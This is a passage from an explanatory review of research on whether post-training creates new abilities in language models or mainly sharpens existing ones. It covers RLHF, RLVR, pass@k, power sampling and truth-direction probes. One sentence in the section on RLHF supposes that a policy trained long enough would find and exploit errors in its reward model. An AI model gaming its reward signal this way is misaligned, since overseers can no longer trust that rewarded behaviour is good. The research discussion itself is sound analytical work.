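### GPT-4's exams before and after

For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice sections of 28 exams, including school subjects, law-school admission and sommelier certification. The base model averaged 73.7% and the version after RLHF averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training does not substantially alter the base model's capability.

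Scores on single exams moved much more. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Some of this may be chance, since the drop in microeconomics amounts to only four of 30 questions. But a flat average could also hide real gains in some subjects and losses in others.

The prompt matters here too. OpenAI showed the models several solved questions with explanations, then had them write an explanation before choosing an answer. This showed the base model what to do, so the result supports the view that the two models are equally competent when given a good prompt. OpenAI left free-response questions out of the comparison because its way of sampling those answers probably favoured the model that could follow instructions. The finished model had presumably also been through SFT, and comparing only the first and last versions can't separate the effects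 of SFT from those of RLHF.

By contrast, base models scored far below their post-trained versions on written answers in *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis. Human graders gave 2.5% of the available marks to the base version of Ministral 3 14B and 2.7% to that of DeepSeek V3. The base models replied to every question but seldom provided the analysis it called for. They also had different prompts and output limits from the post-trained models, so the gap measures what each model did on request, not how much linguistics it knows.

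### Where a little training falls short

Two groups of critics argued that the early experiments had mostly tested what is easiest to change. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several facts. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant fitted to each case, so each doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by about the same factor. Performance had not levelled off after a handful of examples, although this relationship can't hold all the way to 100% accuracy.

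They also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers of Llama 3 models into errors of format, reasoning and, for mathematics, calculation, to see which kinds disappeared with training. A hundred examples fixed most of the format errors, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size, which for mathematics was 7,500 problems.

Their most damaging result for LIMA came from fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The LIMA version got 14.7% of GSM8K test questions right, and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to these questions, using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time. LIMA's main evidence was preference judgements, which are evidently a poor guide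 to whether an answer is correct, although people might have judged these answers differently from GPT-4o.

Raghavendra and colleagues take the steady gains as a sign that models don't learn all their capabilities in pretraining. They acknowledge that the models may have been learning to apply reasoning they already had. Their experiment can't rule this out, because it measures how accurately the models answer after different amounts of training and doesn't test whether the base model would sometimes have found the same solutions if sampled many times.

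A further test of theirs shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's knowledge cutoff. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, while a version fine-tuned on multi-step questions, with no new information about the events, answered 32%. The gain must have come from better use of old knowledge, including better guesses. When they then supplied the news, the fine-tuned model was also better at learning and using it, so post-training can prepare a model to acquire knowledge it didn't get from pretraining.

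Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to divide the effect of post-training into a shallow part and a deep one. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation h by a matrix W to get the raw scores for the next token. They replaced W with W + ΔW, froze the rest of the base model, and fitted ΔW to match the chat version's token probabilities as closely as possible. They call whatever this changed output layer can reproduce *superficial knowledge*, because the computation of h stays the same.

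With Llama 2, the new output layer alone eliminated toxic and harmful responses in the tests. On average, it recovered 78% of the chat model's gain on TruthfulQA and 58% of its gain in mathematics. The share for truthfulness was higher at 7 billion parameters, where the base model gave true and informative answers to 34% of questions, the version with a new output layer 66%, and the chat model 68%. This suggests that the base model's final activations already contained most of what it needed to favour the true answer. However, the fitting data included the chat model's responses to 717 TruthfulQA questions, so familiarity with that kind of question may explain some of the gain.

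One of their mathematics examples shows what the new output layer did not fix. A customer buys three kinds of pastry by the dozen, with subtotals of $204, $160 and $330. The base model just added the three prices per dozen. With the new output layer, it gave the right steps and subtotals but a total of $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. Even when given the chat model's correct working, the base model's own top choice for the first digit of the total was 8. In Lin and colleagues' token count, this would be one difference among dozens of agreements, even though it makes the answer wrong.

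Chen et al. and Liu et al. agree on the GSM8K scores of Llama 2 13B before and after Meta's post-training, so one can compare the two groups' adaptations.

| Version of Llama 2 13B | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 11.4% |
| URIAL prompt | 17.7% |
| New output layer only | 22.6% |
| Steered by the 7B chat model | 26.4% |
| Meta's chat version | 32.4% |
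| Steered by a 7B model fine-tuned on GSM8K | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuned on GSM8K itself | 51.0% |

None of the light, general-purpose methods matches the chat version, but fine-tuning on about 7,500 relevant problems easily beats it. For mathematics, the subject of the training examples seems to matter more than whether the training included RLHF.

The output layer may not be the right place to draw the line between shallow and deep changes, because a simple change can occur earlier in the model. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, finds that post-training mostly changes how a model turns what it represents into an answer, for better or worse, and that this change is not confined to the final layers. A change to the output layer can also be very large, since that layer has about 131 million weights in Llama 2 7B.

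### Measuring the adaptation in bits

Defenders and critics of the hypothesis were partly arguing about definitions, because nobody had said what counts as a capability or how much training is too much to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace both notions with the program lengths introduced earlier.

In their framework a task T consists of possible inputs, a probability for each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. For GSM8K the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The *task complexity* at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

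C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The program P must be self-contained. If it may also read the weights θ of a model, the definition becomes:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

The information a model contains about a task is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on the task without the model, minus the length of the shortest program that does so with access to the model. This definition extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, to tasks with many inputs and imperfect scores. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that many useful tasks need a long program on their own but only a short one with access to a pretrained model.

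Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short programs in three ways:

- **Prompts.** The program stores a few worked examples and puts them in front of each question, with or without a description of the task as in URIAL.
- **Training data.** The program stores a set of examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
- **Weight changes.** The program stores a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, and attaches it to the model.

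Stored text takes up little space because the model compresses it. A token to which the model gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Each weight in an adapter usually takes 16 bits. The count includes the program's own code but not Python or its standard machine-learning libraries, which any such program would use.

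The 4,358-bit program that raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K is no longer than a short paragraph of text. If it was prompt-based, as most of the shortest programs were, 3,704 of those bits were overhead code and only about 650 were the compressed prompt. That is too little to encode English, arithmetic and a way of planning solutions, so those abilities must come from the weights. This is the best evidence in the debate that a base model can have a substantial skill it doesn't show when simply asked.

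Raising the same model's score further, to 78.4%, took a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as long, and even the largest programs did not improve on that substantially. In general, prompts gave the best scores among the shortest programs, training data in the middle range, and weight changes among the longest. For translation from English to French, a program of only 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Olmo3-7B needed about 25 million bits to reach its best score on following precise instructions, such as a ban on commas, compared with 5 million for mathematics. This is a little surprising, because following instructions sounds like a matter of style.

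Vergara-Browne and colleagues use these curves to answer both critics. Raghavendra and colleagues had shown that a few examples do not bring performance to its maximum. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis doesn't require a few examples to be enough, because the information needed depends on the target score, and very high scores may require a lot. They answer Chen and colleagues by arguing that changing only the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model. On GSM8K, this method produced programs that were neither short nor accurate compared with the alternatives, so its failures don't show that the missing skill requires deep changes to the model.

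The reply to Chen and colleagues seems right to measure superficiality by information rather than location, but the reply to Raghavendra and colleagues makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If the target score and the permitted length can both vary, and only "many" tasks need to behave this way, hardly any single result could count against it. The curves are more useful than the verdict. They are consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that more data keeps helping for some time, and with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the first large gain takes very little.

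The same method can show what pretraining and post-training each contribute. With a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B, no program that the team tried got above 1.1% on GSM8K, while with the pretrained model the best reached 67.6%. Post-trained models were already close to their best scores with programs of about 10,000 bits, so longer programs had hardly any effect. Before post-training, it took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to bring out that competence.

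Post-training also raised the best scores of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. Its highest GSM8K accuracy rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and its highest score for following instructions from 49.6% to 70.5%. The team found no program that got the base model to 82.8%, even among those that replaced all its weights. If post-training only made existing skills easier to reach, one might expect some longer program to do so.

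This gap is hard to interpret because all the measured lengths are upper bounds, and a better search might find shorter programs or higher scores. Some of the bounds are probably very loose. SmolLM3's base model reached its best mathematics score with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the model itself. But the data used to train those new weights compresses to about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should be more than a thousand times shorter.

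Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included material from the training sets of the two tests. To reduce this problem, they repeated the comparison on translation and on a test of logical inference. They also count only the first stage of SmolLM3's training as pretraining. Its developers trained it on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training, and that intermediate stage may account for part of the rise. That post-training used 37.5 billion distinct tokens, about 50,000 times as much text as LIMA used. Olmo 3's post-training combined SFT with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much any one method contributed, and it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

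## Whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks creates new ability

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the strongest case against the idea that reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model can already do. Because a program checks the answers, developers can train for a long time with less risk of over-optimisation, and researchers can compare which problems the model solves before and after training. New abilities from RLVR would show that a model can gain abilities from its own graded attempts, but would not prove that RLHF creates any.

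### Counting the problems a model can solve

Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. The formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, requires the model's true success rate p, which researchers have to estimate. Putting an estimated rate into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. The standard method is to draw n responses, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

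pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong responses. Suppose 2 of 10 responses are right and k is 3. Of the 120 ways to choose three responses, 56 include only wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The simpler formula, with a success rate of 0.2, would give 49%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

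Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, but in 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen to 50%. If a trained model is ahead at k = 1 and the base model catches up as k grows, the likeliest explanation is that training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. If it had learned to solve many new problems, it should have kept its lead.

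One weakness of this test is that it counts lucky guesses as evidence of ability. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Because k is limited, the test can also miss an ability that the base model has but rarely shows, and that ability may then look new after reinforcement learning.

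### Evidence that training mostly sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions that other teams had trained directly from them using RLVR. The models were mainly Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the tests included six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models generally caught up when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

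They also trained the 7B model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Solved on first attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In this run, further training made the model more accurate but reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. But on MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems, all six reinforcement learning algorithms tested left the model slightly above the base model at 256 attempts, with scores of 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. The evidence is stronger for the claim that the trained model's large lead nearly disappears with many attempts than for the claim that the base model always overtakes it.

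To check whether the base model was guessing, Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on problems it rarely got right. Among the hardest GSM8K problems it solved, 24 of 25 had at least one valid solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning. The base model then had a valid solution to five of six hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model to four of six. These samples are small, but they suggest that luck explains little of the base model's success. Guessing is much harder in code, where a program has to pass a set of tests, and the curves there looked similar. But the starting models for code had already been instruction-tuned, so that comparison doesn't involve a true base model.

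Pass@k can also detect an expansion in what a model can solve. A 7B model fine-tuned on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek R1 scored well above its base model at every k tested. This kind of training, called distillation, gives the smaller model solutions it didn't have to find itself.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a smaller test with a similar result. Given 64 attempts at each of 30 mathematics problems, Qwen3-14B solved 20 before reinforcement learning and 19 after 200 steps of it. The ten problems it had failed before training remained unsolved. Verma took this as decisive for that setup and cancelled a planned longer run. A difference of one problem is too small to show that training narrowed the model's abilities, and a short run doesn't show what a longer one would do, as Verma partly acknowledges. The starting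 model also has a thinking mode, so it had probably already been through post-training.

### Getting the gains without training

If RLVR only concentrates probability on responses the base model already favours, a different way of sampling from the base model should have a similar effect. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested this without changing any weights. They aimed to sample each complete response with a probability proportional to pᵅ, where p is its original probability and α is usually 4. A response twice as likely as another then becomes 16 times as likely. This method, called power sampling, uses no reward or checker.

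A simpler way to favour likely text is to lower the temperature, which makes probable tokens more probable one step at a time. The results can differ considerably from those of raising the probabilities of whole solutions. Suppose a model has three ways of solving a problem. One begins with "Let" and has a probability of 0.4, while the other two begin with "First" and have a probability of 0.3 each. Raising the probabilities of the whole solutions to the fourth power gives the "Let" solution a 61% chance. Doing the same to the first token alone makes the model begin with "First" 84% of the time, although each solution that begins this way is less likely than the "Let" solution.

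Nobody can calculate pᵅ for every possible response and normalise the results, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. Their program generates a block of text, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then randomly keeps either the old or the new version, with odds that depend on the probability the base model assigns to each. With ten such rewrites per block, the method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives single-attempt accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last row shows a version trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, the common RLVR algorithm described earlier.

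| Method | MATH500 | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Trained with GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling closed 87% of the gap between the base model and the trained one, without the loss of variety that usually comes with RLVR. Lowering the temperature alone closed 67%. As in the experiments with prompted base models, much of the apparent benefit of training came from testing the base model under poor settings. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version of power sampling that runs 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy.

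*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reported a different result on harder problems, the 120 from AIME 2022 to 2025. RLVR raised the accuracy of a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the 2024 and 2025 problems, power sampling gave no meaningful improvement over always choosing the most probable token. On MATH-500 it recovered only 18% of the gain from training, partly because the base model in this comparison was already sampled at a fairly low temperature. With power sampling, more of the long AIME responses were repetitive or ended without an answer, so a better sampler might recover more.

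Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4% of positions. This raised accuracy to 18.4% and recovered about 90% of the gain from training. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

The rest depended on choosing the right token at the right place. When the team kept the same opening and positions but used the base model's most probable token, accuracy reached only 14.7%. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but making the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of positions lowered accuracy to 4.5%. Verma also found that, in a sample of 2,048 tokens, the 5% where the starting model was most uncertain accounted for half of the total change in log probability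 from training.

These experiments separate two processes that are both called sharpening. Power sampling favours responses to which the base model assigns high probability, whether or not they are correct, while RLVR favours responses that the checker accepts. On easier problems, likely answers are often correct, so the two have similar effects, but on hard problems the reward seems to supply information that the base model's probabilities don't.

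That information did not clearly extend the range of problems the model could solve. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. Together, they solved 67.5%, which is clearly better than the trained model alone, though the lead over the base model may be due to chance. The trained model's own pass@k may therefore understate how useful its choices are, because the base model can explore more varied solutions around them.

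The importance of a few tokens also weakens one of Yue and colleagues' arguments. They found that, for two AIME problems, the trained model's responses were about as predictable under the base model as the base model's own most likely responses. But their measure, perplexity, averages over every token, so a response can be predictable on average and still contain a few decisive tokens that the base model would seldom choose.

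### Evidence that training can expand what a model solves

Mingjie Liu and colleagues claimed the opposite in *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer than usual and on unfamiliar kinds of reasoning tasks. They reported that on some of these tasks the starting model never succeeded, however often they sampled it, while the trained model always did.

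The KL penalty normally measures movement from the starting model, but ProRL periodically resets that reference point. If each reset makes the current policy the new reference, each round can multiply the odds of a correct answer again, so the theoretical limits discussed earlier, which apply to one round of training, needn't hold over a long series of rounds. In the earlier example with β at 0.2, one round raised an answer's probability only from one in a million to about 0.015%. A second round would raise it to 2.2% and a third to 77%, provided that the policy samples the answer at some point and reaches the optimum each time.

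Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested its models with far more attempts, up to 16,384 per question on some tasks. Across 3,404 questions, the second version of the model solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Many of the large gains were in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version of the model succeeded in 96% of single attempts and the starting model in 12%, yet both solved every question within 2,048 attempts.

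The earlier version kept its advantage up to the largest number of attempts tested on three types of task: one-dimensional pattern puzzles, a task called boxnet, and colouring graphs with 20 vertices. These are the study's best examples of expansion, although even here the starting model might have caught up eventually. The starting model had also learned from DeepSeek R1's reasoning, so it wasn't strictly a base model.

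Some of the losses may arise because RLVR usually maximises the average success rate on a single attempt. By that measure, raising one problem from a 50% success rate to 90% counts as much as raising forty problems from zero to 1%. But with 256 attempts at each of those forty, a model with a 1% success rate would solve about 37.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising the logarithm of the success rate instead. For a success rate p,

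log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Each power (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance of failing k times in a row, so the new objective rewards succeeding at least once in k attempts, for every k. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The new objective multiplies each problem's learning signal by 1/p, which is 100 for a problem solved 1% of the time and 2 for one solved half the time. GRPO's weights for the same two problems are about 10 and 2.

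The method averages the learning signal over the successful responses rather than over all attempts. With N attempts, the approximation includes the first N terms of the series, so more sampling improves the objective itself. On mathematics problems, the resulting models used repeated attempts up to 20 times more efficiently than models trained with GRPO. Like GRPO, however, the method provides no learning signal when every attempt at a problem fails.

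### Agents that gather information

A model that can use tools can also solve problems by obtaining information during an attempt. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, extend pass@k to this case. PASS@(k, T) is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of interaction with the environment. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model may have to look up who directed the film and then search for that person. If each attempt allows only one search, extra attempts don't help unless the model already knows or guesses part of the answer.

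The experiment started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already post-trained model, and gave it a search tool. One version was then trained with reinforcement learning on 200 questions, and another with SFT on expert solutions to the same questions. The table shows how many test problems, out of 100 of each kind, each model solved at least once in 64 attempts of up to five rounds each. The mathematics problems used no tool, and neither version was trained on related problems.

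| Type of problem | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues describe the last row as a substantial expansion. But reinforcement learning gained five problems and lost one on each kind of search question, so the result doesn't show a special advantage for dependent searches. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 22% of the time. In mathematics, three problems changed in each direction even though the model had no mathematical training. It is reasonable to treat the gains over the starting model as suggestive.

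The difference between the two kinds of training is clearer. On dependent searches, the reinforcement learning version solved nine problems that the SFT version didn't, while the reverse happened once. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to learning from the model's own attempts, since both versions trained on the same questions. They also conclude that reinforcement learning shifted the agent towards strategies it already had, and mainly improved how it used the information it found, not what it searched for. If so, a model can solve some new problems just by using its existing strategies better, which means that sharpening and expansion partly describe the same change.

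SFT can preserve range better than reinforcement learning does. When Wu and colleagues trained the same 7B mathematics model both ways on one dataset, reinforcement learning scored higher on Minerva with a single attempt (41% to 36%), but SFT scored higher with 256 attempts (67% to 55%). The quality and variety of the demonstrations probably matter a good deal.

*KARL* (2026) describes a larger search agent that Databricks trained from the open model GLM 4.5 Air. The agent learned from two kinds of task: finding an item that meets several conditions, and writing reports from biomedical papers. It also improved on four kinds of search task that it hadn't trained on, such as calculating figures from long financial reports. The paper argues that reinforcement learning did more than sharpen existing abilities. Memorised training answers can't explain the improvement on untrained tasks, but the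 starting model may already have had the relevant search skills and used them unreliably.

### Teaching a model to combine skills

Researchers seldom know everything a base model saw in pretraining, so it is hard to tell whether a solution is new. They can partly avoid this problem with controlled experiments, in which they first teach a model particular skills and then test whether reinforcement learning can combine them. These experiments also test the assumption behind the earlier ten-step example, where practice on short problems made long ones solvable.

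*Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of problems in finite-field arithmetic, which uses a limited set of numbers. In each part, the model had to evaluate or reverse a function, and later parts used earlier results. Some models first learned from demonstrations that included two-part chains but none longer. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts then improved these models greatly. The same training produced no improvement in models whose demonstrations had taught the separate skills without any chains.

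So reinforcement learning could extend a way of combining skills but couldn't create it from nothing. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with the earlier *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), in which Lifan Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has only learned separately. A possible explanation, in line with Qu's argument, is that the models in Yuan's study combined the skills by chance more often before training, so there was more to reward.

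*OMEGA* (2025) tested a harder kind of transfer, in which the model practised mathematical skills separately and then faced problems that required two of them together. Training often raised accuracy on the separate skills above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to the combined problems, though they did so better when the two skills were conceptually close. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. Performing each step reliably is therefore not always enough, and the model may also need some practice in recognising which steps a problem calls for and passing results between them.

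### Why the studies disagree

The next table counts the problems that changed status in the comparisons that report both gains and losses. The number of attempts per problem ranges from 64 to 16,384, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Training and test | Problems tested | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-14B | 30 | 0 | 1 |
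| ProRL, second version, on mathematics | 1,547 | 9 | 62 |
| ProRL, second version, on other tasks | 1,857 | 39 | 113 |
| Search agent, independent searches | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Search agent, dependent searches | 100 | 5 | 1 |

The variety of tasks seems to matter. ProRL's gains were proportionally larger outside mathematics, on which its starting model had already been heavily trained. A model that can already solve nearly every problem in a benchmark has little room to improve on it. The weakest starting model in Wu and colleagues' comparisons, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, solved 83 mathematics problems after training that it couldn't solve before, and failed 104 that it had solved. The newly solved problems made up 10% of its successes, against 2% or less for the six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

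Longer training alone is not enough to widen the range of problems a model can solve. In Yue and colleagues' run, every additional 150 steps reduced that range. Wu and colleagues found that it can also grow and then shrink to below where it started. ProRL combined long training with several measures to keep the model exploring, so it is difficult to tell which of them produced its gains. Objectives that give more weight to rare successes address the narrowing more directly.

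In tasks with several rounds of interaction, an agent gets feedback before the attempt is over. It can use the results of one search to correct the next, and training can improve each of these decisions. This is a good reason to expect agent training to expand ability more than training on mathematics problems with a single final answer. The existing comparison, with 100 problems per category, is too small to confirm this.

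The pass@k comparisons here also use open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The companies with the strongest models generally keep the base versions private, so outsiders can't run the same test on them. Results from small models and fairly short training runs don't establish the limit of what reinforcement learning can do at a much larger scale.

### What carries over to RLHF

In RLHF, as in RLVR, the model learns only from its own responses, so both methods share the mechanism that produces sharpening. A short run of RLHF on single replies also resembles the conditions in which RLVR mostly made existing successes more frequent. RLHF should therefore do much the same with a base model's knowledge and reasoning.

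The evidence for expansion carries over less well to RLHF, because it depends on the checker. A program that tests the final answer will reward a correct solution even if nobody anticipated its approach. A reward model is trained on earlier human judgements, so it may rate an unfamiliar correct solution below a familiar wrong one. ProRL found new solutions through prolonged training, but training an RLHF policy for that long would also give it time to find errors in its reward model.

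RLHF could still, in principle, improve an ability by making individual steps more reliable, if labelers or the reward model can recognise good steps. This would help most with long tasks and very little with one-step questions like the one about the broken mirror.

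## Truth directions in models before fine-tuning

RLHF can make a model answer that the glass breaks, but the base model may already carry information about which answer is true. Since 2022, researchers have looked for such information in models' activations. In several base models, they found that the activations for true and false statements mostly fall on opposite sides of a simple boundary. They call the direction from the false side to the true side a *truth direction*.

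### Subtracting one average from another

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used what may be the simplest method for finding a truth direction. They fed a model easily checked statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", one at a time, and recorded the activation at each statement's final full stop in one of the middle layers. They then subtracted the average activation for the false statements from the average for the true ones to get the direction.

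Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose two true statements give the activations (2, 1) and (3, 2), and two false ones give (0, 1) and (1, 2). The averages are (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 1.5), so the truth direction is

(2.5, 1.5) − (0.5, 1.5) = (2, 0)

The probe classifies a new statement by projecting its activation onto this direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The threshold is 3, the score of the point halfway between the two averages, (1.5, 1.5). An activation of (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 1 = 5, which is above 3, so the probe classifies the statement as true. An activation of (1, 0) scores 2, so the probe classifies it as false.

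Logistic regression, the more common way to fit a linear probe, finds the direction that best separates the labelled examples. With these four points and no other constraints, that direction would be (1, −1), because the first number is larger than the second in both true examples and smaller in both false ones. The probe would therefore classify (1, 0) as true. The two methods disagree because logistic regression corrects for the way the two numbers rise together within each group. The numbers might do this if they also reflected something unrelated to truth, such as the size of the city.

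Marks and Tegmark show that such a correction helps with new statements of the same kind, and they add the correction to their own probe for such statements. But the corrected direction is a worse estimate of what changes inside the model when a statement is true instead of false. Adding (2, 0) to either false activation gives one of the true activations. Adding (1, −1) to the false activation (0, 1) gives (1, 0), which is unlike any of the examples.

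### Searching without labels

Both of these methods need someone to label which statements are true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a method that needs no labels, with questions that people can't answer reliably in mind. The method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be right answers to a clear question.

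The method turns each question into two texts, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and records an activation for each. It subtracts the average "yes" activation from all the "yes" activations, and does the same for "no", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives the two texts probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. The method adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

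[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.04. If both probabilities are 0.5, the terms are 0 and 0.25, which gives a higher total loss. If both are 0, the second term is 0 but the first is 1.

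This formula does not determine which end of the direction corresponds to true statements. Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on each test set and reported the better result, though they describe a way to identify the true end without labels in principle. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) later applied a simpler label-free method to 14 models from six families. This method takes the dominant direction of the differences between matched true and false statements, and it also leaves the true end undetermined.

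Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review and answering questions about a passage. One model had trained on most of these datasets. Across the other five, the researchers' method averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after adjusting for their bias towards one answer, and logistic regression trained with labels gave 83.7%.

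Only one of the six models, GPT-J, was clearly a base model. At least four of the others had been trained further on labelled tasks. On GPT-J, contrast-consistent search reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 56.0% for asking the model directly and 78.1% for logistic regression trained on labels. The information was evidently in the model, but it was much harder to find without labels.

When the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the fine-tuned model UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on its activations stayed at about 83%. The misleading prompt had little effect on the accuracy of most of the other models, so the evidence for this gap comes from a single model, which was not a base model.

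### From one topic to another

A probe trained on statements about cities might learn only which city names go with which countries. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, checked for this by training a classifier on five topics and testing it on a sixth. They used 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Their models were Meta's OPT-6.7b, a base model, and LLaMA2-7b, also a base model judging by its name, since Meta adds "chat" to the names of its chat versions.

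With the best layer for each model, the classifier averaged 71% accuracy on OPT and 83% on LLaMA2. It did best on statements about cities, at 92% with LLaMA2, and worst on those about chemical elements, at 69%. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models' training data contained less about the elements. When OPT was given a few labelled examples and asked whether a statement was true, its accuracy was about 54%, barely better than chance. A classifier trained on the activations of BERT, an older and smaller language model, did no better, so the wording of the statements alone doesn't easily reveal whether they are true.

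The classifier also scored "The world is round and rotates" above "The Earth is flat" (0.62 versus 0.03), even though OPT gave the false sentence a probability thousands of times higher, presumably because it is short and common. The classifier was less reliable on 245 sentences that OPT had generated. Its accuracy on these was about 71%, even after the researchers had used some of them to choose the cut-off.

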